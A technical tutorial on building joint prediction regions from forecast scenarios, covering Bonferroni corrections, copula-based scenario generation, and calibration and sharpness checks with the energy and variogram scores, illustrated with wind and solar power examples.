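# Multivariate prediction regions from forecast scenarios: how to build them and how to judge calibration and sharpness

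## What a joint prediction region is, and why separate intervals do not give one

When an outcome consists of several numbers, a prediction region is a set of possible outcomes that should contain the actual outcome with a stated probability. For example, the outcome may be a wind farm's output in each of the next 24 hours, and the region is correct only if it contains all 24 values. Other examples are power prices at several places and inflation in each of the next twelve months. The number of quantities in the forecast is its dimension, d.

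Forecasters often deliver such a forecast as a set of scenarios. A scenario is one random draw from the joint predictive distribution, the probability distribution that the forecaster assigns to all d quantities together. For the wind farm, one scenario is one complete simulated day. Scenarios are also called trajectories, paths or ensemble members. *Multivariate Prediction Intervals for Photovoltaic Power Generation* (Golestaneh and Gooi, 2018) uses 500 of them to describe solar output over the eleven hours from 7 am to 5 pm.

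The more familiar marginal interval is a prediction interval for one quantity that takes no account of the others. A 90% marginal interval for noon runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the scenarios' noon values. The 90% is the nominal level, which statisticians write as 1−α, where α is the probability of a miss. Some power-system papers, including Golestaneh and Gooi's, write α for the nominal level itself, so it is worth checking a paper's definition of α before copying a formula from it.

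Separate prediction intervals for each hour together form a box, the simplest shape a prediction region can have. On a chart the box looks like a band, and a 90% label beside it could refer to each hour or to the whole day. The box is a 90% prediction region only if the label refers to the whole day. To check this, we compute the joint coverage, which is the share of days on which the values for every hour lie inside the region. A region is calibrated if its joint coverage agrees with its nominal level, and sharp if it is small. Size is usually measured by volume, which for a box is the product of the interval widths.

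### How far joint coverage can fall

If each of the d marginal intervals covers its own quantity with probability 1−α, the probability that they all cover their quantities at once lies between max(0, 1−dα) and 1−α (Wolf and Wunderli, 2015, *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions*).

If each hour's interval contains the observed value on 90% of days, all 24 values lie inside their intervals on at most 90% of days, because every such day is also a day on which the noon value lies inside its interval. The share reaches 90% only if the values for all 24 hours fall outside their intervals on the same days.

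Each of the d hourly intervals misses the observed value on a share α of days. In the worst case, no two intervals miss on the same day, so the days with at least one miss add up to a share dα. The share of days with no miss is therefore at least 1−dα. Once dα exceeds 1, the only lower bound left is zero. This argument is called the union bound, or Bonferroni's inequality.

If the misses are independent of each other, the probabilities multiply and joint coverage is (1−α)^d. For intervals with a nominal level of 90%, the numbers are these:

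| Quantities (d) | Lowest possible joint coverage | If misses are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 6 | 40% | 53% | 90% |
| 11 | 0% | 31% | 90% |
| 24 | 0% | 8% | 90% |

Even with a stricter marginal level, joint coverage can fall well below that level. *Empirical Simultaneous Prediction Regions for Path-Forecasts* (Jordà, Knüppel and Marcellino, 2012) gives an example with six periods and a 95% interval for each. Under independence, all six intervals contain their outcomes only 73.5% of the time.

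The shortfall also appears in real data. Golestaneh and Gooi built marginal intervals for the eleven solar hours at 19 nominal levels, from 5% to 95%, and checked how often a day's entire measured curve stayed inside them between June 2013 and January 2014. The marginal intervals were very poorly calibrated. Golestaneh and Gooi also built boxes from scenarios to contain the whole day, and these were far wider, especially at low nominal levels.

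Separate intervals do not give a joint region even when they are taken from good scenarios. In *FARCH* (2026), a model for daily curves, the pointwise band comes from simulated next-day curves that include the dependence between times of day. Taking quantiles at each time separately discards this dependence, and the band carries no guarantee for the curve as a whole. Correcting each interval with past forecast errors does not help either if each hour is corrected separately. In *Think Before You Forecast*, Liang, Hong and colleagues (2026) set a separate correction for each lead time and each variable, so they claim only the usual marginal interpretation for the result.

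The word "marginal" has a second meaning in conformal prediction, which sets the size of regions from past outcomes. There, "marginal coverage" means coverage on average over all situations, rather than in each kind of situation. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) uses the term this way for a region that covers an entire future path. A joint region can therefore have marginal coverage in the conformal sense.

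### Why the marginals cannot say where in the range the truth lies

Twenty-four hourly intervals at 90% produce 2.4 misses a day on average, whatever the dependence between the hours, because the expected misses for each hour add up. Dependence affects how those misses are spread over the days. All 24 intervals might miss together on one day in ten, with no misses on the other nine, which gives a joint coverage of 90%. The misses could also be spread evenly, with two or three every day, and joint coverage would then be zero. Each interval is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so a forecaster who checks the hours one at a time will see no difference.

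Jordà and colleagues grant that the common practice in economics of drawing only per-period intervals has some justification, because it controls the expected share of periods in which the outcome falls outside its interval. A joint prediction region instead controls the probability that the whole path stays inside the region.

Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that marginal distributions alone do not generally determine the probability of an event that involves several variables. They start from Sklar's theorem, which splits any joint distribution into its marginals and a copula, a function that describes all the dependence between the variables. Infinitely many copulas fit the same marginals, so two joint distributions can agree on every single hour and still give different probabilities that all 24 values lie in the box. Their proof contrasts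 two extreme copulas, one in which two quantities always rise and fall together and one in which the first always rises as the second falls.

Central 90% intervals leave 5% of the probability on each side. If two quantities move in lockstep, they fall outside their intervals together, and joint coverage is 90%. If they move in exact opposition, one falls above its interval whenever the other falls below, so joint coverage is again 90%. If they are independent, it is 81%. Joint coverage therefore depends on how often the misses coincide, and a strong negative correlation makes them coincide just as a strong positive one does. The sign of the correlation does matter for one-sided 90% limits, such as a ceiling that output should stay under, where lockstep gives 90% joint coverage and exact opposition gives 80%.

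Forecast errors in neighbouring periods tend to have the same sign. If inflation exceeds the forecast this month, it will probably exceed next month's forecast too. Zbyněk Šidák proved in 1967 that, for jointly normal errors and correctly centred intervals, correlation of either sign never lowers joint coverage below its value under independence. A wind forecaster with 24 good marginal intervals can therefore reasonably expect joint coverage above 8%. How far above depends on the joint distribution, which marginal intervals do not specify.

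Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed time-series foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on many series, and found that two-thirds produced only single values or a separate distribution for each step. The Chronos model generated whole paths, but its successors, ChronosBolt and Chronos-2, produce quantiles for each step. Their developers report that this made them faster and more accurate, but a user who wants a region for the whole path must get the dependence between steps from another source.

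### The Bonferroni repair and its price

The union bound can also be used to correct this. If each of d intervals misses with probability at most α/d instead of α, the probability that at least one misses is at most α, so joint coverage is at least 1−α under any dependence. For a 90% box over 24 hours, each hour needs a 99.58% interval (1 − 0.1/24). Jordà and colleagues say this is by far the most common adjustment when forecasters make one at all.

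With normal errors, raising each interval's coverage from 90% to 99.58% extends it from 1.64 to 2.87 standard deviations on either side, so the band becomes about three quarters wider at every hour. How much of that extra width is needed depends on how strongly the errors at different hours are related. If they are independent, almost all of it is needed, because the wider box contains 90.5% of days. (Šidák's version assumes independence, sets each interval at 99.56% and gets exactly 90%.) If the errors are perfectly correlated, the wider box contains 99.58% of days, and the plain 90% intervals would have been enough.

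Bonferroni intervals are wasteful because the union bound counts a day with five misses as five days with a miss, and positive dependence makes misses more likely to occur together. *Conformal prediction regions for dependent censored lifetimes* (2026) shows that the bound overstates the probability of at least one miss if and only if two or more misses can happen together. In the limiting case worked out there, the gain from setting the region jointly ranges from a factor of 1 for independent lifetimes to a factor of d for lifetimes in lockstep. Time series fall in between, toward the wasteful end. *Model-free Bootstrap Prediction Regions for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports that Bonferroni bands cover much more than their nominal level, particularly when the intervals are correlated, as they are when the dimensions are successive times.

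A second difficulty is that the Bonferroni guarantee assumes correct marginal intervals, which are hardest to get right this far into the tails. A 99.58% interval runs from the 0.21% quantile to the 99.79% quantile. With 500 scenarios, about one scenario lies beyond each limit, so the edge of the band depends on one or two extreme draws. The problem is worse when a model supplies quantiles only between 10% and 90%, because the limits must then be extrapolated, and Perez-Diaz and colleagues consider such extrapolation unreliable.

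Wolf and Wunderli also let the user tolerate a few misses. A region for 24 months, for example, might count as successful if it contains at least 22 of the monthly values. In the example of Jordà and colleagues, six independent 95% intervals contain all six values 73.5% of the time, but at least five of them 96.7% of the time. An inflation forecast that is right for 23 months and poor in the last one is arguably not a failure. That argument is much weaker for a power line that overloads in one hour of the day, and Wolf and Wunderli rightly leave the choice to the user of the forecast rather than the statistician.

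### A score for the shape, a threshold for the size

Almost every method for building a region comes down to two choices. The first is a nonconformity score, a function s(y) that gives a single number for how far a possible outcome y lies from what the forecast expects. The other is a threshold c. The region is then the set of all outcomes whose score is at most c:

R = { y : s(y) ≤ c }

The score determines the region's shape, and the threshold determines its size. One possible score is the largest standardised deviation over the hours, max |yₖ − mₖ| / σₖ, where mₖ is the centre of the forecast for hour k and σₖ is its spread. This score stays below c when every hour lies within mₖ ± cσₖ, so the region is a box. Another is the squared distance (y − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − μ), where μ is the vector of centres and Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors. It gives an ellipsoid whose tilt depends on the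 correlations between the errors. Both scores reduce the 24 hourly values to a single number, whose quantile is easy to find.

An example from Wolf and Wunderli shows how the two choices interact. (Theirs concerns an estimate of two means, but the same geometry applies to prediction.) Suppose two independent quantities have standard normal errors and the nominal level is 95%. If the score is the distance from the centre, the region is a circle of radius 2.45. If the score is the larger of the two absolute deviations, the region is a square that extends 2.24 from the centre in each direction. Both contain the outcome 95% of the time, but the circle is sharper, with an area of 18.8 compared with 20.0 for the square. However, a user who needs separate limits for the two quantities has to draw a square around the circle, and that square has an area of 24 and covers 97%. The original square is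 better for this user because it is smaller and still covers 95%. Either shape can reach the right coverage with a suitable threshold, but the shape determines how large the region must be.

The threshold can be set from the scenarios. With 1,000 scenarios and a nominal level of 90%, it is the 900th smallest scenario score, so the region contains 900 complete scenarios. (Other methods grow a box around the scenarios without starting from an explicit score.) Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that such a region reflects only the model's own uncertainty. If the scenarios are too narrow or miss the dependence between hours, the region will have the same fault, even though it contains exactly 90% of them.

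The threshold can also come from past outcomes. Each earlier day's outcome is scored against the forecast for that day, and a quantile of those scores becomes the threshold. This method, called conformal calibration, guarantees average coverage if past and future days are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The scenarios may still determine the region's shape, but their errors then make the region larger than necessary rather than reducing its average coverage.

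Power-system studies have also used trial and error to choose the scale of an ellipsoid, which they called the "uncertainty budget", according to *Ellipsoidal Prediction Regions for Multivariate Uncertainty Characterization* (Golestaneh, Pinson and colleagues, 2017). Nobody could then say in advance how often the ellipsoid would contain the outcome.

### Who needs a region

Scenarios hold more information than a region, so for some purposes they should not be reduced to one. Stochastic programming, which looks for the decision with the best average result, takes scenarios directly. Golestaneh, Pinson and colleagues list three other kinds of optimisation that need a region as input. Robust optimisation looks for the decision whose worst result over a set of outcomes is least bad, interval optimisation works with lower and upper limits, and chance-constrained optimisation requires the decision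 to respect its constraints with a stated probability. Joint coverage matters here because if a plan is safe for every outcome in a region, and the region contains the outcome with probability 90%, then the plan is safe with probability at least 90%. This conclusion does not follow if the region is made of marginal 90% intervals. *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2021) chooses its method for this use from the beginning.

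The other users are people who read forecast charts. Jordà and colleagues mention the Swedish Riksbank, the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve among the central banks that publish forecasts of whole paths. A reader may want to know, with 95% confidence, how high inflation could rise over the next twelve months. Wolf and Wunderli use this question to show why twelve marginal 95% intervals are not enough. Their joint coverage can be anywhere from 40% to 95%, and it would be 54% under independence. Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, reviewed the main forecasting reports of the seven G7 central banks and found that three gave no explicit measure of uncertainty, not even marginal intervals.

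Marginal intervals are appropriate when each decision concerns only one moment. Perez-Diaz and colleagues give the example of a furnace alarm that should sound whenever the temperature leaves its range for that minute. An engineer planning maintenance on a computing cluster needs a joint region, because the load must stay within limits throughout the next 24 hours.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

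Coverage alone is a poor goal. The output of a wind farm cannot fall below zero or exceed the farm's capacity, so a box that runs from zero to full capacity in every hour contains the outcome every day but gives the operator no new information. Issuing that box on nine days out of ten and an empty region on the tenth gives exactly 90% coverage without any skill. Small size alone is also a poor goal. Becker and colleagues note that a forecast that puts all its probability on one point is perfectly sharp and very likely wrong.

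*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) is the source of the accepted way to combine calibration and sharpness, which is that the forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration here means the statistical consistency between forecasts and observations, so judging it requires many cases of both. Sharpness is the concentration of the forecasts and depends only on them, so one can measure it before any outcome is known.

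They use a small simulation to show why both calibration and sharpness are necessary. Each day has its own number μ, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and forecasts that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always forecasts the long-run distribution, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The ideal forecaster's 90% interval extends 1.64 to either side of its mean and the climatological forecaster's extends 2.33, but both cover the outcome on 90% of days. The standard check of calibration at the time was a histogram of where the outcomes fall within the forecast distributions. It is flat for both forecasters, so only the width of their intervals distinguishes them.

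Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that maximising sharpness subject to a sufficiently strict form of calibration would lead to the ideal forecast. They deliberately stated the conjecture loosely, and they showed that none of their three basic forms of calibration is strict enough by itself. Gneiting and Katzfuss later added, in *Probabilistic Forecasting* (2014), that the forecaster should maximise sharpness "on the basis of the available information set". For example, a forecaster who has only yesterday's weather data cannot produce as sharp a forecast as one who has this morning's, even without making any mistakes.

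For regions, the principle means checking calibration first, then comparing volumes only among regions that contain the whole outcome as often as they should. Twenty-four marginal 90% intervals, one for each hour, form a smaller box than the Bonferroni intervals do. But unless the intervals all miss on the same days, that box contains the whole day's outcome less than 90% of the time, so its smaller volume is not an advantage.

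## Getting scenarios whose dependence can be trusted

Scenarios can be wrong about a single hour, for example by putting noon output too high, or about how the hours depend on each other. Both faults carry over to a region built from the scenarios. Overstated dependence tends to make a box too small, and understated dependence makes it larger than necessary. If the real errors over 24 hours are independent but the scenarios move in lockstep, a 90% box is no wider than the marginal 90% intervals and contains only 8% of actual days. If the real errors move in lockstep but the scenarios treat them as independent, the box is almost as wide as the Bonferroni box and contains 99.6% of days.

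Pinson and Girard (2012), in *Evaluating the quality of scenarios of short-term wind power generation*, observed that forecasters almost always checked the marginal distribution for each lead time and overlooked the dependence between lead times.

### The Gaussian copula, step by step

A forecaster who already has good marginal forecasts can keep them and add the dependence separately. *From probabilistic forecasts to statistical scenarios of short-term wind power production* (Pinson, Papaefthymiou and colleagues, 2009) describes a way to do this that is still widely used. The method estimates from past forecasts how errors at different lead times depend on each other, then applies that dependence to today's marginals. F̂ₖ denotes the forecast distribution function at lead time k, and Φ denotes the standard normal distribution function.

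1. For each past forecast and each lead time, compute uₖ = F̂ₖ(yₖ), the probability that the forecast gave to values up to the outcome yₖ. If the marginal forecasts are calibrated, these numbers are uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert them to normal values, zₖ = Φ⁻¹(uₖ).
3. Estimate the covariance matrix Σ of the vectors z = (z₁, …, z_d).
4. Draw as many new vectors from the normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ as there are to be scenarios.
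5. Map each component back through today's marginal forecast, yₖ = F̂ₖ⁻¹(Φ(zₖ)).

For example, if noon output on some past day fell at the 80th percentile of its forecast, then u = 0.80 and z = 0.84. If a new draw has z = −1.28 at noon, then u = 0.10, and that scenario's noon value is the 10th percentile of today's noon forecast. Only the dependence is Gaussian, so the marginals can have any shape. This is useful for wind power, whose distribution is often lopsided near zero and near full capacity.

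Pinson and colleagues let Σ drift with the seasons and the weather. After each new vector z they update it as

Σ_new = λ Σ_old + (1 − λ) z zᵀ

and rescale the result so that its diagonal stays at 1. They set λ to 0.995, which gives a memory of about 200 hourly forecasts, or a little over a week, and they concede that the choice is rather arbitrary.

They tested the method on a 21 MW Danish wind farm, with 16,900 forecasts of up to 43 hours ahead and 10,000 scenarios for each evaluation. The transformed values were close to standard normal, with an average standard deviation of 0.95. The scenarios also reproduced the marginal forecasts well, but step 5 ensures this whatever Σ is, so this check could not have revealed a wrong Σ. The evidence on dependence is a pair of plots. After 300 hours, Σ had strong correlations between errors at 12 to 32 hours ahead, and after 2,500 hours it did not.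 Pinson and colleagues take this as a reason to keep updating the matrix, and suggest that the weather forecasts had missed a daily cycle. Some of the change may be noise. Even 200 independent observations leave a standard error of about 0.07 on a correlation near zero, and forecasts issued an hour apart are far from independent because they share 42 of their 43 target hours.

Estimating fewer parameters can reduce that noise. A 24-hour forecast has 276 pairwise correlations. In *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025) replace them with a single parameter ρ and set the correlation between steps i and j to ρ^|i−j|. With ρ = 0.9, neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.9 and hours twelve apart have 0.28. They take ρ from the autocorrelation of the series itself, whereas Pinson and colleagues use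 forecast errors. A series with a strong, predictable daily cycle can have a high autocorrelation even if its forecast errors are barely correlated, and a box built from such scenarios would be too small.

Another option, the Schaake shuffle, takes the dependence from historical data without fitting a copula. It starts with, say, 100 past days and 100 forecast values for each hour, then reorders each hour's forecast values so that their ranks match those of the past days. If the 37th past day had the highest noon value and the third-highest 1 pm value, the 37th scenario gets the highest noon forecast and the third-highest 1 pm forecast.

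A Gaussian copula also makes extreme values in two hours nearly unrelated far enough into the tails, unless their correlation is exactly 1. This matters for regions at high nominal levels, because a storm may well push both hours to their extremes together. A vine copula can represent such joint extremes. It builds the joint distribution from two-variable copulas, one for each pair. The first layer links pairs of variables directly, and each later layer links two variables after allowing for others already in the structure. Each pair can have its own type of copula, including types in which extremes tend to occur together or low values are more closely tied than high ones. A vine for 24 hours needs 276 pair copulas, although forecasters often simplify the later layers. *Gradient-Boosted Generalized Linear Models for Conditional Vine Copulas* (2024) lets the strength of each link depend on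 conditions such as the weather. Golestaneh and Gooi compared two copulas on their solar data before building boxes.

### Models that draw whole futures

Other forecasters generate complete scenarios directly. The oldest approach is autoregressive. The model draws a value for the first step, treats it as observed, draws the second step, and so on. This produces dependence naturally, but 500 scenarios of 24 steps require 12,000 model evaluations, and an early error can grow because later draws build on it. Baron and colleagues compared autoregressive paths with their copula paths for three foundation models, using ten paths per series. On daily data from the M4 forecasting competition, the copula was between 3.7 and 100 times faster, and its paths scored as well or better on both marginals and dependence. They attribute the improvement in the marginals to errors not accumulating from step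 to step.

Diffusion and flow models instead turn random noise into a scenario. A diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps, while a flow model learns a velocity field that carries noise to data. *PathFM* (2026) trains a flow model on complete futures, with all series and steps together, then compresses it to speed up sampling. *Generative forecasting with joint probability models* (Wyrod, Chattopadhyay and Venturi, 2025) offers some evidence that learning several steps together helps. On two standard chaotic systems, models of short runs of consecutive states gave better short-term forecasts and more accurate long-run statistics than models of the next state alone.

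A model that samples whole futures can still get their dependence wrong, and its published scores may not test the dependence that matters for a prediction region. *FaCoDiff* (2026) presents a diffusion model for several series and reports joint scores computed separately at each time step. These scores test the dependence between series at 3 pm, for example, but not the dependence between values at 3 pm and values at 4 pm.

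The same caution applies to weather ensembles. A physical ensemble runs a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions. AIFS-ENS, the machine-learned ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, starts its runs from the perturbed conditions of the centre's physical model, according to *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026). Its developers trained it with a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is computed for one quantity at a time. *STIPP* (2026), a study of weather forecasts for the French Alps, notes that this score is insensitive to correlations between quantities. The dependence between places must therefore come from the model's structure, because training does not directly penalize errors in it. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports that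 this can work. The user still has to check whether it has worked for the 24 hours or the six wind farms in a particular region.

### The energy score and the variogram score

To grade a whole scenario set against an outcome, forecasters generally use two scoring rules. Let x₁, …, x_m be the m scenarios and y the outcome, each a vector of d values. The energy score is

ES = (1/m) Σₛ ‖xₛ − y‖ − (1/2m²) Σₛ Σᵣ ‖xₛ − xᵣ‖

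where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance and lower scores are better. The first term is the average distance from the scenarios to the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between scenarios. Without it, the best strategy would be to put every scenario at one central point. With a single quantity, the energy score is the CRPS.

The double sum includes the zero distance between each of the m scenarios and itself, so it understates the spread by a fraction 1/m, which is 10% with ten scenarios and 0.2% with 500. The "fair" version in *STIPP* corrects this by dividing by 2m(m−1), and it is the one to use when comparing forecasts with different numbers of scenarios.

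The variogram score looks at differences between components:

VS = Σ_{j<k} wⱼₖ ( |yⱼ − yₖ|ᵖ − (1/m) Σₛ |xₛⱼ − xₛₖ|ᵖ )²

For each pair of hours j and k, the variogram score raises the absolute gap between their values to a power p, usually ½, and compares the observed result with the scenario average. The weights wⱼₖ let the user emphasise some pairs, such as neighbouring hours.

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review, classes the energy score as strictly proper and the variogram score as proper but not strictly proper. The energy score therefore penalises any error in principle, but according to *MVG-CRPS* (2024) it detects errors in the mean well, errors in variance less well, and errors in correlation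 poorly.

The variogram score has the opposite weakness. Adding 10 MW to every hour of every scenario changes neither the gaps between hours nor the score, as *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) points out. The score can also be the same for forecasts that differ in both spread and dependence. For two normal quantities with equal means, a common variance σ² and correlation ρ, the gap has variance 2σ²(1−ρ), so a forecast with variance 1 and correlation 0.5 gets the same score as one with variance 0.5 and no correlation. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) calls this an intrinsic difficulty, since small gaps in a single observed vector could be a sign of either low variance or strong correlation. A good variogram score is therefore evidence about dependence only once the marginals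 have passed their own checks.

The choice of score can change which forecast ranks best. In a Danish example, *Recent developments in multivariate wind and solar power forecasting* (Sørensen, Nystrup and colleagues, 2022) compares two forecasts of one wind farm. One uses a stochastic differential equation, which produces smooth, correlated paths, and the other draws independent normal values around a point forecast. The independent draws had the better CRPS, 0.0706 against 0.0731, because the equation's intervals were too narrow. The equation had the better variogram score, 3.00 against 3.42. Before either set of scenarios is used to build a prediction region, the equation's marginals need to be widened and dependence needs to be added to the independent draws.

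### When the scores miss wrong dependence

Propriety is a property of a score's average over infinitely many outcomes, but a forecaster may have only 30. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) measures how often common scores detect a known error in samples of realistic size. It uses 19 pairs of distributions in 16 to 4,096 dimensions, each pairing a true distribution with a forecast that has one fault. For each pair, it computes a score's power, which is the probability that the faulty forecast scores significantly worse than the true distribution at the 5% level with 30 outcomes.

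They sized every fault so that the log-likelihood, the most powerful test possible, would detect it 80% of the time. The log-likelihood requires the forecast's density, which a set of scenarios does not provide, so the question is how much power a forecaster loses by using other scores. The table gives some of their results, averaged over the dimensions, using the number of scenarios that most favours each score. The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the mean and covariance matrix of the scenarios.

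| Fault in the forecast | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mean in every dimension | 84% | 83% | 10% | 38% |
| Misses an equal correlation between all pairs | 9% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Misses correlations within separate pairs | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| Adds an equal correlation that does not exist | 9% | 18% | 11% | 29% |

A score that couldn't detect errors would reach 5% by chance. The last row is the most worrying when building a box, because invented correlation makes the box too small, and both the energy and variogram scores detect it less often than missing correlation. The Dawid–Sebastiani score does best on correlations, but the test distributions in those rows are normal, which favors it. It failed when the true distribution was a mixture of two normal distributions.

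These figures need careful interpretation because the faults are deliberately subtle. The missing correlation is about 0.21 for every pair in 16 dimensions, and 0.0012 in 4,096 dimensions. A wind forecaster who ignores a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring hours makes a much larger mistake. In a test closer to practice, Marcotte and colleagues fitted a model to solar production at many plants and treated it as the truth, with 9,864 dimensions, 30 outcomes and 100 scenarios. When they broke all the correlations, the energy and variogram scores detected it every time, and the CRPS 5% of the time. When they added a small constant to every value, the CRPS detected it every time, the energy score 19% of the time and the variogram score 5%. In their model of a plant operator's decisions, the added constant reduced profit by 5.1% and the broken correlations reduced it by 2.3%.

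Testing on more outcomes increases a score's power. Under the normal approximation that the study uses, a score with 25% power on 30 outcomes would reach 80% with about 200. A forecaster with a year of daily 24-hour forecasts has 365 outcomes, though neighbouring days are not fully independent. Academic benchmarks have far fewer. Marcotte and colleagues list standard datasets with 240 to 60,000 dimensions on which papers compare models using 5 to 57 outcomes, often only 7. A ranking from such a benchmark is weak evidence about which model has the right dependence.

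Later work supports the finding that the energy score responds weakly to dependence. In *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) took marginal forecasts from three foundation models on 14 tasks and changed only how the values were matched up into scenarios. Every method used the same values for each series and step, so any difference in score came from dependence. With 100 scenarios, adding correlation over time improved the variogram score across time by 21.6% relative to independent matching, and the energy score by 2.7%. Adding correlation between series improved the corresponding variogram score by 4.7% and the energy score by 0.02%. The gain between series appeared on only 11 of the 14 tasks.

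Their comparison is easy to repeat on any set of scenarios. Shuffling each hour's values among the scenarios keeps every marginal but destroys the dependence, and both versions can then be scored on past outcomes. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) does much the same by replacing its model's learned correlations with zeros and scoring the forecasts again. If the original scenarios do not score better than the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that their dependence is better than none. A better score is only weak evidence that the dependence is right, because scenarios with too much correlation may also beat the shuffled ones.

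A more direct check is to score the quantity that determines the region. For a box, that is the largest standardised deviation over the 24 hours. This is a single number for each scenario and each outcome, so the ordinary CRPS can score it, and its distribution changes with the dependence between hours. A user who cares about total energy can score the daily sum in the same way. Rank histograms can check the calibration of both quantities.

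### How many scenarios are enough

A region built from too few scenarios is only approximate, even if the model is perfect. With 500 scenarios, a 95% region leaves only 25 outside, and those 25 determine where its edge lies. If a fixed region has probability q under the model, the share of m independent scenarios that fall inside it has a standard error of √(q(1−q)/m).

| Scenarios | Expected outside a 95% region | Standard error of the share inside |
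|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 points |
| 500 | 25 | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.2 points |

The region must be fixed because one fitted to the scenarios follows their chance features and will hold a larger share of them than of new draws from the same model. Consider the smallest box that contains all 500 scenarios for 24 hours. At any one hour, the chance that a new draw lies above or below all 500 is 2/501. If the hours are independent, the box contains a new draw only 91% of the time. Building the shape from one part of the scenarios and setting the size with the rest corrects this. Drawing more scenarios also helps, and takes little computation with a copula, but it does not correct errors in the copula's correlations.

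The difficulty is most serious when there are no more scenarios than dimensions. Just as three points always lie on a plane, 50 scenarios for three wind farms over 24 hours, which make 72 quantities, vary in at most 49 directions. Their covariance matrix Σ has zero variance in at least 23 directions, so it has no inverse. Without the inverse, neither the squared distance (y − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − μ) that defines an ellipsoid nor the Dawid–Sebastiani score exists. An ellipsoid drawn only in the directions in which the scenarios vary would have zero volume and miss practically every outcome.

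Having slightly more scenarios than dimensions is not enough. With 50 normal scenarios for 24 quantities, the covariance matrix can be inverted, but the scenarios' average squared distance from their own mean is 23.5, while the average for a new draw from the same distribution is 50. A threshold taken from the scenarios' own distances would therefore be much too small, and the ellipsoid would contain far fewer outcomes than its nominal coverage implies. With 500 scenarios, the problem nearly disappears because the averages are 24.0 and 25.3.

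Weather ensembles often have about 50 members, because each one requires a separate run of the model. A forecaster who cannot get more can shrink the sample correlations towards zero, which makes the covariance matrix invertible, or impose a simple correlation pattern such as ρ^|i−j|. A box scaled by each hour's spread needs no inverse. The same limit applies to the past outcomes used to fit a copula. A year of daily outcomes cannot determine the full 720 × 720 covariance matrix for ten wind farms over 72 hours, however many scenarios the forecaster then draws from the copula.

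## Building a box around the scenarios

A box gives every hour its own lower and upper limit, so an operator can read it off a chart. To build one from scenarios, we choose the 2d limits so that the stated share of scenarios stays within the limits at every hour. Many different boxes hold 90% of the same scenarios, but they differ in volume and in how often they will contain an outcome that was not among the scenarios.

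### Widening the marginal intervals

The most direct method starts from the marginal intervals and widens them until enough complete scenarios fit. Kolsrud (2007), in *Time-simultaneous prediction band for a time series*, proposed it under the name "adjusted intervals". It needs only a set of simulated paths and makes no assumption about their distribution. For a nominal level of 1−α, the steps are:

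1. Set each hour's limits to its marginal interval at level 1−α.
2. In every hour, move the upper limit out to the next higher scenario value and the lower limit out to the next lower one.
3. Count the scenarios that lie inside the limits in every hour.
4. If their share is below 1−α, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Bessa (2015) brought joint intervals to wind forecasting in *From Marginal to Simultaneous Prediction Intervals of Wind Power*, applying two published methods to Gaussian-copula scenarios for three wind farms. Golestaneh and Gooi used adjusted intervals for their boxes for solar power forecasts.

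A small example can be worked by hand. Suppose a forecaster has ten scenarios for a wind farm's output in two successive hours, in MW, and wants an 80% box:

(30, 32), (35, 38), (40, 41), (44, 40), (48, 50), (50, 53), (55, 52), (60, 63), (66, 70), (72, 58)

In each hour, the marginal 80% interval leaves out the lowest and highest of the ten values, which gives 35 to 66 MW in the first hour and 38 to 63 MW in the second. The box formed by these intervals has an area of 775 and contains only seven of the ten scenarios. The three outside it are (30, 32), which is too low in both hours, (66, 70), which is too high in the second, and (72, 58), which is too high in the first.

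Widening the box once moves the limits to 30 and 72 in the first hour and to 32 and 70 in the second. The box then holds all ten scenarios, and its area more than doubles, to 1,596. But moving only the first hour's upper limit, from 66 to 72, would have added the scenario (72, 58), giving a box that holds exactly eight scenarios with an area of 925.

The algorithm overshoots because each pass moves all 2d limits at once. Each limit moves past one scenario value, so a single pass can add up to 2d scenarios to the box. With 500 scenarios for 11 hours, that is up to 22 scenarios, or 4.4 percentage points of coverage. Drawing more scenarios makes these steps smaller.

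Instead of repeating the passes, a program can rank the scenarios in each hour and record each scenario's "depth", which is its closest position to the top or bottom of any ranking. For example, (60, 63) is third from the top in the first hour and second from the top in the second, so its depth is 2. The marginal box in the example holds the seven scenarios with a depth of at least 2, and the widened box holds those with a depth of at least 1. Adjusted intervals therefore have a nonconformity score based on ranks rather than distances in MW, which makes them suitable for lopsided distributions, such as wind power near zero.

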